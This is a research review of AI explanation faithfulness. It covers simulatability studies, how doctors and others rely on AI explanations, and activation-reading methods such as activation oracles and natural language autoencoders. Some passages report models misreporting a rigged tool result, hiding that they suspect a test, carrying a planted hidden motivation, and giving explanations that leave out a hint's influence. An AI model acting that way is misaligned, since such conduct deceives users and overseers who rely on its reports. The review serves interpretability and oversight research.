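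In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested rationales from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may leave a company. Each model made a yes/no decision, or in one dataset a moral choice, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted that model's decision in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

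The similar cases also came from the datasets, which avoids unrealistic inputs, such as a patient whose details are medically inconsistent. There were about 7,000 pairs in total, and in most of them at most two features differed.

Raw gains are hard to compare when observers start from different accuracies, because an observer that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

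NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

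All 18 models had positive average scores, from 0.11 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 scored 0.35 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.28. So the better explanations removed about a third of the errors. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently give better explanations of their own behaviour.

Some errors would remain even with perfect explanations, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. An observer that knew each model's most common answer to each question would score 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 0.36 and 0.35, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

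Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict that a small change in the input would change the answer. When the model kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. Better observers benefited less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 0.23, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34. An even stronger observer might benefit even less.

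The averages also don't show that some explanations were very misleading. Across the ten models with published figures, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. On moral dilemmas like this, the average NSG was only 0.06, compared with 0.43 for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −0.30 on the dilemmas, meaning its explanations made observers' predictions worse.

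For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user were more helpful than the raw chain of thought, which seems to contradict Hong and Roth. But the chains of thought averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, so an observer may have had trouble finding the important parts. Hong and Roth prompted the model to cite evidence from the passage, and its chains of thought averaged only 31 to 36 words. Some of the explanations for users were also not post-hoc rationales, because Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first.

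### Do models know something about themselves?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a plausible explanation helps an observer regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If a model's explanation of itself were only a reasonable guess, an explanation from an equally capable outside model should help the observer just as much.

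In all five families, the models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 0.359 with their own explanations and 0.317 with other models' explanations. Gemma 3 had the smallest difference, with 0.350 and 0.332.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned the low salary, entry-level job, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

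Mayne and colleagues take such results as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outsider cannot get from their inputs and outputs. There are at least three other ways to account for the advantage:

- A reasoning model may be able to consult the reasoning it wrote before answering. This cannot be the whole story, because the Gemma 3 models do not write such reasoning and still had a small advantage.
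- A model may have learned general facts about its own behavior in training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues raise this possibility in a summary of their paper, as a simpler alternative to a model examining its own reasoning.
- The same beliefs may shape both the decision and the explanation. If a model has learned that new employees often leave, it will tend to use this when deciding and to mention it when explaining anyone's decision, including its own. Its explanations would then fit its behavior better than an outsider's, even if it had no access to how it had decided.

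A fairer test would let the outsider learn about the model first. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 examples of whether particular changes to a prompt had affected one model's behaviour, once with examples about Qwen and once with examples about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. The models were small and only had to answer yes or no, and a similar experiment with planted hints did find an advantage for models predicting themselves. Still, the result shows that an outsider with enough examples can sometimes predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can.

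Whatever its source, the advantage is a small part of the total gain. Explanations from models in other families achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of a model's own explanations, close to the share in Hong and Roth's experiment. Observers apparently benefit mostly from a sensible account of which facts matter to the decision, which another capable model can often supply.

### Surprising behavior

Sensible explanations are less useful when a model does something strange. *Would this change your answer?* examined unexpected responses, mostly to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that generates random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min" but could return numbers higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 responses.

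The observers had to predict whether a change like this would affect the behavior. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve any of the five observers' predictions. Training these models to explain such behavior helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, which seems likely. A description of an employee has only a handful of features, so an observer learns a lot from being told which two or three matter. An ordinary prompt has many more possible influences, and most people and most models would not mention a variable's name as one of them.

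Training a model directly for predictability has had similarly uneven results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that helped a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. When the questions contained planted hints, the second model's score for telling whether a hint had changed the answer rose by 35 points on a 100-point scale. When the questions were changed in more varied ways, its accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement on hints also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. The models had evidently learned to report a familiar kind of influence, which is much easier than describing their behaviour in general.

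## What each explanation does to people's decisions

Most people who read an explanation are deciding something, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, rather than trying to predict what the model will do next. A good explanation would help them accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing would help them accept correct advice but make it harder to reject wrong advice.

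### Chest X-rays with text, a heatmap or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text and heatmaps directly, in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested a finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged it not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

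The X-rays came in four sets of 20. Participants saw no explanations with one set, saliency maps with another, free-text rationales with a third, and both with the last. The researchers told them that a different AI made the suggestions for each set, so that their opinion of one AI would not affect their opinion of the next. The same image classifier actually made all the suggestions. Grad-CAM produced the maps, and a text generator trained on sentences from radiologists' reports wrote the rationales. The generator wrote each rationale after receiving the classifier's suggestion, so the rationales were post-hoc.

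Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy with text alone was 7.3 points lower than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types. Text apparently made people a little more willing to agree whether or not the AI was right, so its benefits and harms roughly canceled out.

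Participants nevertheless liked text best, giving it an average rank of 1.85, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Text and heatmaps together averaged 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and heatmaps alone 3.11. Participants also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. This effect may depend on the setting, since *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither text nor labeled highlights significantly changed how accurate people thought an AI was.

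### Good explanations of bad advice

Kayser and colleagues also examined how the quality of an explanation affects its reader. Three experienced radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for clinical correctness. If the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation identified features of the X-ray relevant to that suggestion. A wrong diagnosis can therefore have a fairly correct explanation, for instance one that describes a cloudy area that is there but has another cause.

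The researchers split the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gives four cases:

| | AI's suggestion is wrong | AI's suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated explanation | Revealing: the reader may notice the error | Confusing: the reader may reject good advice |
| Higher-rated explanation | Misleading: the reader may accept bad advice | Convincing: the reader may accept good advice |

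In one misleading case, the AI suggested alveolar hemorrhage, bleeding into the small air sacs of the lungs. The radiologists judged this wrong but rated the explanations highly, and participants who saw an explanation were more likely to agree with the AI. Across all the misleading cases, participants who saw text explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree than those who saw no explanation.

The same tendency helped in confusing cases, where participants were better off ignoring the explanation's faults. Their accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both. People seem to forgive a faulty sentence more readily than a faulty heatmap. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which an AI correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of eight readers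 thought its heatmap focused on the wrong region. All eight had first judged the lesion benign, and seven did not change their minds. The researchers picked this single case because it was controversial, and the readers might have rejected the advice even without a heatmap.

Text and heatmaps together worked best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Perhaps participants could use the heatmap to find the place the text described and check whether the description was right.

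A doctor who doesn't know whether the advice is right cannot know whether the explanation matches it, so doctors couldn't choose to use both kinds of explanation only in matching cases. But matching cases may be more common in ordinary use than in the experiment, because the radiologists usually gave lower ratings to explanations of wrong advice, and the researchers then selected X-rays to spread the ratings evenly. Several differences were only just significant, and some were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of using both kinds in matching cases remained significant.

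### The effort of checking

People may over-rely on text explanations because a sentence takes more work to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose, not always consciously, between accepting an AI's answer and making the effort to verify it or do the task themselves. Accepting the answer takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. They think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

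One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only this answer, while others also saw the path to the exit. The path was either drawn on the maze or written beside it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawing and the list contained the same information, but someone with the list had to trace the route through the maze to find the mistake.

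Drawn paths made no difference in easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance, but they reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Written directions led to more overreliance than drawn paths in both medium and hard mazes, and were no better than no explanation.

Two more experiments support the idea that effort matters. In one, the drawn path turned blue after going through a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in this version, although only 15 people tried it. In the other, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and relied on wrong answers less when the reward was 50 cents.

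On this account, words themselves do not cause overreliance. Directions are a clumsy way to describe a path, but a sentence can be easier to check when the reason has no location. In the restaurant scene, a reader can quickly consider whether a waitress carrying several plates might not know who ordered what, while a heatmap of the scene contains no claim to check. The drawn paths were also much more informative than a saliency map, because each was a complete solution to the maze. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that attention or gradient scores would reduce overreliance.

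Effort can explain only part of the X-ray result. Written directions left overreliance at about the same level as no explanation, but text in the misleading X-ray cases made people more likely to agree with the AI. Participants also spent longer on each X-ray with text (42.8 seconds) than with a heatmap (39.6) or no explanation (36.0), so they were not just skipping the explanation. The results probably differ because a sentence in the style of a radiologist's report can persuade people in a way that a list of directions doesn't. Kayser and colleagues suggest that text may encourage trust because it sounds assertive or human.

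### Text and highlights from the same model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with written material in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4 supplied a judgment, a highlighted version of the tutor's words and a written reason. The researchers arranged the examples so that GPT-4's judgment was right 80% of the time.

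The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions. Errors measure overreliance when the AI was wrong and underreliance (rejecting good advice) when it was right.

| | Tutors, AI wrong | Others, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Others, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| Advice only | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Advice and highlights | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
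| Advice and text | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Advice, highlights and text | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Text explanations significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either. This difference came mainly from the tutors. For the other participants, adding either text or highlights to the advice raised overreliance by about four points.

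Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. The best group was right 76.8% of the time, less often than if it had always accepted the AI's judgment. Explanations also slowed people down. They took 10 to 13 seconds per example with explanations, compared with about 6 or 7 seconds with advice only.

Unlike in the X-ray experiment, adding highlights to text did not significantly reduce overreliance. The highlights may have been a less useful check because GPT-4 chose them itself, along with its judgment and its reason. The X-ray heatmaps were calculated from the classifier in a separate step, so they could look wrong even when the text sounded right.

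### Expertise and wrong explanations

People can only reject a bad explanation if they know enough to see what is wrong with it. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* with 136 people who had some knowledge of birds. Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI identified six of the birds correctly and six incorrectly, and three of the explanations in each group were correct.

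Some participants saw text from a model by Hendricks and colleagues, who also produced the explanation of the western grebe. An incorrect text explanation contained a factual error, such as giving a cerulean warbler a gray head. The other participants saw the three training photographs that were most similar according to the model's features. This kind of explanation was correct if all three birds belonged to the species the AI had named, and incorrect if at least two did not. The experiment did not include heatmaps.

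Incorrect explanations hurt non-experts most. With text explanations, non-experts' accuracy was 48.8% when the explanations were correct and 42.9% when they were incorrect. With photographs, it was 49.3% and 36.7%. Experts exceeded the AI's accuracy of 50% even when the explanations were incorrect.

But when the AI named the wrong species, photographs that correctly showed that species could mislead experts. Experts who had identified the bird correctly before seeing the AI's answer kept their answer only 29% of the time with these photographs, compared with 57% with incorrect ones. The three matching pictures apparently made the wrong species seem more credible, as the higher-rated explanations did for wrong diagnoses. With text, there was no significant difference of this kind. Morrison and colleagues do not conclude that either format is better.

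They also varied how confident the explanations sounded, using words like "definitely" in some and "might be" in others. This had no significant effect on reliance, which is some evidence against the idea that people overrely on text because it sounds assertive. The test changed only a few words, though, and a sentence can sound authoritative in other ways.

Incorrect explanations may have lasting effects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI that explained its answers in text. Incorrect explanations made people's decisions worse, and people also did worse later when they classified buildings without the AI.

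### Heatmaps can mislead too

The evidence does not consistently favor heatmaps over text. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians made the most false diagnoses when they used heatmaps. The best method was a written report with a box drawn around the relevant part of the image, but 32% of diagnoses made with it were still false and 20% were partly false. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, whatever the method. However, each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so the ranking could easily depend on which images the researchers chose.

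This result does agree with the X-ray experiment in one respect, since text worked best in both when it appeared alongside something that showed a location. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found a similar pattern. Experts who saw explanations made up of named concepts were right 75% of the time, and those who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

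An early user study suggests that heatmaps alone may be of limited help. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Participants first looked at 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. The half who also saw saliency maps of these examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others.

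Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the network responded to. Among participants who saw saliency maps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. Without maps, only 54.6% were, and participants more often mentioned general properties such as the background or the colors. Poor lighting or low contrast can also cause a network to fail, but neither belongs to a particular region of the image. The researchers therefore worry that maps could draw attention away from such causes. For example, a doctor studying a bright patch on a heatmap might pay less attention to the whole X-ray being underexposed.

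Participants also overestimated the network, predicting that it would succeed on 67.3% of the photographs when it succeeded on 42.9%. They did worst on photographs where the network missed an animal, predicting the miss only 36.7% of the time. The maps of earlier misses didn't help much, because the map for an animal that the network failed to detect usually highlights very little.

### Better decisions without faithful explanations

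These experiments on advice measure what people decide, and none tests whether the explanations were faithful. Kayser and colleagues state that their correctness ratings concern the X-ray, not the classifier's reasoning. In the maze experiments, the researchers created both the answers and the paths without a real AI, so there was no computation for the explanations to describe.

When radiologists give a heatmap a low rating, the classifier may have relied on an irrelevant part of the X-ray, in which case the map was faithful and exposed a fault. Or the classifier may have used the right part and the map may have been inaccurate. A doctor could become suspicious in either case, but a developer who tried to fix the classifier in the second case would be wasting time.

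Even meaningless explanations can improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive texts with help from an AI. Some saw heatmaps from the attribution method LIME, and others saw heatmaps that highlighted random words. Both groups made better decisions than people who saw no explanation. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that, in the same experiment, highlighting words increased people's trust in the AI's predictions even when the words were random. If an AI is right more often than its users, anything that makes them trust it more will tend to improve their decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a similar system, except that its random highlights indicated when the model was wrong.

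Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making the AI about as accurate as people working alone, who solved 83.5% of the mazes in a pilot study, so participants had little reason to accept every answer. Experiments with a much more accurate AI are harder to interpret, because participants may do best by accepting every answer.

### Rationales as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues think people should treat a model's free-text rationale as an argument to weigh, not as a report of how the model reached its answer. In medicine, for instance, a model could present the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Different models could also generate arguments for different conclusions, so the doctor would see objections as well as support.

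This proposal makes good use of text's ability to state claims that people can check. A doctor can check whether an X-ray shows a cloudy area and whether that suggests pneumonia without knowing what happened inside the model. The argument can therefore be useful even if the model reached its answer in another way.

The main difficulty is that people are not very good at weighing such arguments. In the misleading X-ray cases, the explanations were fairly correct about the image and still led doctors and students to the wrong conclusion. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which people often found models' rationales persuasive even when the answers were wrong. These experiments presented a conclusion with an argument in its favor, whereas Herrewijnen and colleagues want models to give arguments without a final decision. That might well reduce overreliance, but they have not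 tested it. They suggest experiments comparing people's accuracy, confidence, speed and harmful errors with and without such arguments.

They say that usefulness complements faithfulness but does not replace it. Their warning against acting on unfaithful explanations seems to conflict with their advice to treat rationales as arguments, since the strength of an argument does not depend on who makes it or why. Whether faithfulness matters depends on how the reader uses the rationale. A doctor who uses it to judge how far to trust the model needs it to be faithful, but a doctor who checks every claim against the X-ray and reaches an independent conclusion does not.

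Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia because of a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays, but the rationale describes a cloudy area in the left lung. The cloudy area is there, it supports the diagnosis, and the patient has pneumonia. The doctor makes the right decision, but also learns to trust a model that will predict pneumonia for the next healthy patient from the same hospital.

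## Text produced from the model's internal activations

The rationale in the pneumonia example misled the doctor because nothing tied it to the classifier's computation. A saliency map might have highlighted the hospital's marker, but the doctor would still have had to work out what it meant. Some researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both by training a language model to turn activations into sentences. This text can be as expressive as a rationale, and it is generated from numbers that the model being explained computed on the way to its output.

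A model that explains its own answer can see the question and may make up a plausible reason from it, so the newer methods withhold the input from the model that writes the text. That model receives only activations, so anything it gets right about the input must come from them or from a lucky guess.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. Other researchers had already trained models to explain particular things inside a network, such as what an internal feature represents or what a model has inferred about its user, but Karvonen and colleagues wanted theirs to answer any question about activations.

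An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers run the original model on some text, record its activations, and insert them into a question for the oracle, such as whether the text is positive. The question contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's computation, the method adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, scaled to the same length:

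h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the model had received, some are yes/no questions about a text, and in others the oracle must predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

One test used 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret word, so it could not have learned the words in training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On one of three tests with different kinds of secrets, however, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

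The question can also influence an oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented explanations that fitted the question.

### Natural language autoencoders

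The main method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, needs neither questions nor known answers. It relies on the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model they want to study on a text and record the activation h at one layer and position. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
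2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only z and estimates h from it.
4. Training moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better estimates.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. If AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, the training minimizes the loss

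L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15. The fraction of variance explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect reconstruction.

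This loss does not require z to be readable English, and some early training runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a given text. This alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and a penalty in later training kept the verbalizer close to the same style. Some of the descriptions' form, and perhaps some of their content, therefore comes from one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

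Paraphrasing the verbalizer's descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in what the text means rather than in a code hidden in the choice of words.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line.

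To test this, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results,

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text),

should represent the change from a plan about a rabbit to a plan about a mouse. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of Δ to its activation at the line break. This succeeded about half the time. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the lines made little sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

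This kind of test isn't normally possible with a free-text rationale, because an edited rationale can't be turned back into a change inside the model. The result shows that the description identified something that affects what the model writes. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might only have made that word more likely.

Another experiment makes this less plausible. A user asked for an odd number, but the model almost always gave an even one because its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not directly favor them. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it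 through Anthropic's public interface.

### Checking the text with an attribution graph

The second main case comes from safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so someone who read only the reply would have assumed the tool had returned 491.

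The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the position where the model wrote the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much internal features contributed to an output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of components, which people or other models label. Features labeled as "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before the tool returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its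 own.

The text suggested what to look for, and the graph estimated how much each number mattered. The graph also corrected the text slightly by showing that the model had not completely ignored the tool's result. Scores for the words in the prompt would have been less useful because they would not have covered the model's own 491, an intermediate result that was not in the prompt.

But as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an attribution graph is itself only a hypothesis until researchers change the features and see whether the output changes as predicted. In one experiment they describe, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a graph suggested that the model first identified Texas. When the researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin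 to Sacramento.

### False details and true themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA identified the general subject but also named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before trusting them.

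In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the input. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the input gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several invented names.

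Yet the same descriptions were very informative. A model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time. Some unsupported claims, though not the invented names, may also be true of the activation. For instance, the couplet's first line does not mention a rabbit, so a claim that the model planned to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported even if it was correct.

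When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's researchers reported a flat rate, and the results may differ because the models and judging methods did. Better reconstruction did not make the details more accurate in either study.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* helps explain why. Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims in descriptions from one of the released NLAs, one at a time, and checked whether reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed a topic known to be in the activation. Still, if the reconstructor hardly uses a detail, training does little to correct it.

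### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is true. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to identify the activation from the first claim alone. If so, the score would be the same even if the second claim were false or missing.

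Reconstruction therefore tests only whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A text can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the steering experiments show a causal connection, but this connection does not show what the activation represents. The state the researchers changed from "reward" to "penalty" could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs. Steering could have the same effect in each case.

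This matters most when researchers have no other way to find out what the model represents. Anthropic uses NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the rate would also fall if the model's internal state represented only the artificial style of a prompt.

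Despite their objection, NLAs can still be useful as a source of hypotheses. Anthropic also tested them on a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation, so the correct answer was known. An automated investigator with an NLA discovered the motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% of the time with other tools. An investigator can follow up a false lead and discard it, but someone who relies on the text as a report, without checking it, can be misled.

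Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, directly tested the distinction between identifying a conversation and describing it, using NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model judge had to pick a true account of a conversation from a set that also contained very similar false ones. The score was 0% if the evidence was no more useful than evidence from another conversation, and 100% if the judge always ranked the true account first. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the NLA's description, compared with 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

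Another test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï established whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. An activation oracle's answers did not match the classifier's performance either, although the oracle was asked only a general question, not one about the hint. So text produced from activations, like ordinary self-explanations, can omit an influence on the answer, even when the activations contain that information.

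### Attempted repairs

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce false claims by changing what the training rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Describing it as horizontal rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so a reconstructor that has to give a single estimate does no better on average with this description, and the verbalizer gets no more reward on average for providing it.

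The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either right or up, the description "horizontal" now makes right more likely. The verbalizer can therefore earn a reward for narrowing the possibilities even when this leaves the average unchanged. The table shows the percentage of claims that the input contradicted or did not support.

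| Model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the retrained NLAs' for identifying properties of the text, such as its topic or language. For two of the three models, they were somewhat less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA is only a partial fix, because most of the claims in its descriptions were still unsupported.

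Dingeto proposes training the model under study instead of the models that read it. The method, RECAP, adds simple predictors during training that must recover chosen facts from the model's activations, so the model learns to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In artificial stories where every fact was known, ordinary NLAs developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. With RECAP, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

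The results for a real language model were weaker. On Pythia-160M, a very small model, the descriptions stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP, and almost never without it. A separate classifier that read the activations directly was much more reliable. When an adversary edited the descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the classifier still separated true from false claims with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. Without RECAP, the classifier did no better than chance.

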